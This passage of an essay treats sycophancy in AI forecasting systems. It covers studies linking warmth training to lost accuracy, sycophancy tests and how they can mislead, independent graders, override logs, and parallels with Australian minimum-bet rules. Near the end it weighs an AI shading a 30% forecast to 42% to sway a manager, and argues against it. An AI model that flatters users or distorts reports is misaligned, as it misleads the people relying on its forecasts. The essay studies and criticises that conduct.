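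There is also evidence that training a model to change its tone affects its accuracy. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, rewrote the replies in real chatbot conversations to sound warmer and trained five models on them. The models' error rate on factual and medical questions rose by an average of 7.4 percentage points. When the user also expressed sadness, the warm models' error rate was 11.9 points higher than the originals'. The researchers also trained three of the models on cold rewrites of the same conversations. The changes in their error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall.

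That comparison suggests warmth itself did the damage. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) disputes this for a similar kind of training. It found that much of the loss came from training on conversations unlike those the model had learned from before, whether or not anyone had made them warmer. But it also found that reinforcement learning aimed at empathy weakened factual recall and honesty about beliefs. Either way, a developer that rewards tone should keep scoring facts during the same training, because leaving the probability out of the style reward won't necessarily keep it accurate.

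The main drawback of keeping approval out of the reward may be that users like the AI less. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study rewarded endorsement rather than friendliness, so a manager who wants to hear a forecast of 80% may give a forecast of 30% a low rating even if it is delivered charmingly.

### Independent graders

Firms also have to decide who does the grading. A grader who loses work after giving an unwelcome mark has a reason to take the manager's side. The firm can pay graders a fixed fee and let its audit department choose them, so that the project team can't influence their pay or selection. They would then have less reason to work hard, as Prendergast's theory predicts. The firm could identify careless graders by mixing in questions whose outcomes it already knows.

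Even with fixed pay, managers could shut the scheme down, as some did with corporate prediction markets. To prevent that, someone senior to the project's manager would have to control the budget.

### Published tests of sycophancy

Outsiders can't see how a developer rewards its system, but they can test how the system behaves. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses three published tests. One counts how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user disagrees. Another describes a user's background and beliefs to the model, then counts how often it sides with that user on politics, philosophy or language technology. The third measures how much the model's replies protect the user's self-image, compared with replies written by people. A developer could do well on one test and badly on the others, so it should publish its results on all three.

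Counting how often a model changes its answer can be a misleading way to measure sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) points out that the count depends both on how far a user's claim moves the model and on how firmly the model held its answer. For example, if a claim divides the odds a model gives its answer by 2.7, a model that was 95% sure drops to about 88% and keeps its answer, while one that was 60% sure drops to about 36% and switches. Counting changed answers would classify only the second model as sycophantic, although the claim reduced both models' odds by the same factor. According to the paper, the later stages of training mostly change how firmly models hold their answers.

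Tests for sycophancy can also penalise warmth. *FIGS* (2026) took 50 requests for personal advice and wrote two replies to each, with the same warm opening and the same reasoning. One reply reached the conclusion the facts supported, and the other endorsed the user. An older test called ELEPHANT flagged both as sycophantic, while the paper's new test distinguished them. A developer that trained a system to pass the older test could make it colder without making it more honest.

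The quickest test for forecasts is still to ask the same question twice, once for a manager who believes the probability is 20% and once for a manager who believes it is 80%. With an approval weight of 0.5, the system would report 27% to the first manager and 47% to the second. The tester needs new questions each time, because developers can train on any that are public.

### Logging overrides

A manager can also ignore the forecast, but a log at least makes that visible. In the launch example, the system would record the 30% forecast before the manager saw it. If the manager planned on 80% instead, the log would include the new figure, the manager's name and the reason, and later whether the launch was on time.

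One launch is too little evidence to show who forecasts better. If it is late, the Brier penalty is 0.64 for the manager and 0.09 for the system. If it is on time, the penalties are 0.04 and 0.49. If the system is right about the 30%, its penalty will be 0.25 lower than the manager's on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.46. The firm would need about (2 × 0.46/0.25)², or 14, similar overrides for the average difference to be two standard errors above zero. A large firm could collect that many in a year or two. It would also learn if the managers were usually right, in which case it should stop paying for the forecasts.

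Logs are easy to keep, but managers can evade them. A manager who dislikes a forecast of 30% could keep resubmitting the project with a more optimistic description until the system gives 60%, then log only that answer, so the log has to record every attempt. A manager who has publicly overruled a forecast may also work harder to meet the date, which would make the system look less accurate than it was. And a required reason can become a stock phrase, as it has in the notices that Massachusetts bookmakers send to restricted customers.

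### Explaining limits and requiring minimum bets

The Massachusetts rule requires a bookmaker to explain a limit but not to lift it. Australian racing bodies have gone further and forced bookmakers to accept certain bets. Racing NSW, which runs thoroughbred racing in New South Wales, introduced its rule in September 2014. *Australian Wagering Council hits out at Racing NSW over minimum bet rules* (SBC News, 2014) reported that online bookmakers with a turnover above A$5 million a year had to accept any fixed-odds bet on which they stood to lose up to A$2,000 at city tracks, or A$1,000 elsewhere. The bookmakers' trade body complained that the regulator had not adequately addressed its concerns.

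The limit applies to what the customer can win. The Government of Western Australia, which has a similar rule, gives the example of a A$1,000 limit on a horse at odds of 5. The bookmaker must let the customer stake A$250, which would make a profit of A$1,000 if the horse won. This keeps the cost of accurate customers modest. Someone with a 3% edge would make an average profit of A$7.50 on that bet, and A$30 on the largest bet the bookmaker must accept at odds of 2.

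A bookmaker could easily evade a simple duty to accept bets, so regulators have tried to prevent this. The Government of Western Australia's *Minimum bet limits* forbids bookmakers to avoid the rule by closing, restricting or refusing to open an account, or by offering the customer worse odds. According to Racing NSW's *Minimum Bet Limits*, changes made in 2015 reinforced the requirement to offer everyone the same publicly displayed price. Racing NSW also began publishing the reasons it might accept for refusing a bet. The reasons listed in its *Race Field Standard Conditions 5.7 (d) (9)* (2017) include repeated identical bets from connected people and unauthorised scraping of the bookmaker's website, but not winning too often.

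Customers can challenge a refused bet under Harness Racing Victoria's *Minimum Bet Liability Policy* (2025). They first ask the bookmaker for its reason, and if that doesn't satisfy them, they have 14 days from the refused bet to complain to the racing body. The Australian rule includes something like the Massachusetts explanation, but the customer can use it to get a decision reversed.

There is little evidence on what these rules achieve. Delargy, in *Why can't minimum bet limits work here?*, an opinion column in The Irish Field, says that New South Wales bookmakers had to take back customers they had restricted, including those whose accounts they had closed, and that bettors were pleased. That is evidence that restricted bettors regained access, but it doesn't show whether odds got worse for everyone else. The rules have lasted, and the current version of GRNSW's *Minimum Bet Limits (MBL)*,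 which covers greyhound racing in New South Wales, dates from July 2025. In Massachusetts, the evidence so far covers the wording of the notices, not whether bookmakers limit fewer people.

Bookmakers keep some protection in Australia because the duty starts only a few hours before racing. According to Delargy, it starts at 9 a.m. for afternoon races in New South Wales and 2 p.m. for evening ones. By then other people's bets have corrected many of the early prices, so accurate customers are less of a threat to a bookmaker, who can probably also learn less from them.

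A firm could borrow both ideas for its AI forecasts. The override log corresponds to the duty to explain. The equivalent of a minimum bet would be a rule that whoever approves the advertising budget must see the original 30% forecast, even if the manager's plan uses 80%. The firm would also need to list forbidden evasions, such as switching the system off for one project or rewriting its instructions. The manager could still overrule the forecast, but couldn't hide it from the people who would bear the loss if it is right.

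### The case for tact

Users may reasonably want more from a system than a correct number. A forecaster rewarded only on its Brier score could reply with just "30%", and a manager who learned nothing from that would soon stop asking. People's ratings contain information about whether an answer is clear, relevant and considerate, and a developer that discarded all the ratings would lose that information.

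*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) divides sycophancy into three facets and finds that people tend to think well of a chatbot that scores high on excitement, but not of one that scores high on obsequiousness. A system could therefore keep some of the approval by sounding enthusiastic, without changing its forecast. For example, it can tell the manager that the design work is ahead of schedule, but that the chance of launching on time is 30% and a second supplier would raise that chance the most.

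The harder objection is that an honest forecast may not persuade anyone. Suppose the manager dismisses any forecast more than 40 points below his own. He would ignore a forecast of 30% and book the advertising. He would listen to a forecast of 42%, which is just low enough to make him wait, so the less accurate report would save the firm $90,000.

Shading a forecast works only if the system knows exactly what the manager is deciding and he doesn't know about the shading. A colleague may use the same 42% to decide whether to hire temporary staff, which is worthwhile above 35%, and would hire them by mistake. Once the manager learns that the system shades its forecasts towards his opinion, he will have good reason to read 42% as a lower number or ignore it. The system could instead try to persuade him honestly by showing how often launches happened on time when it had forecast about 30%.

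Some people would rather not know their odds. Someone awaiting medical results, for example, may just want help preparing questions for the doctor. A system can respect that by leaving the number out until they ask for it. When they do ask, it should give them the same number it would give the doctor.
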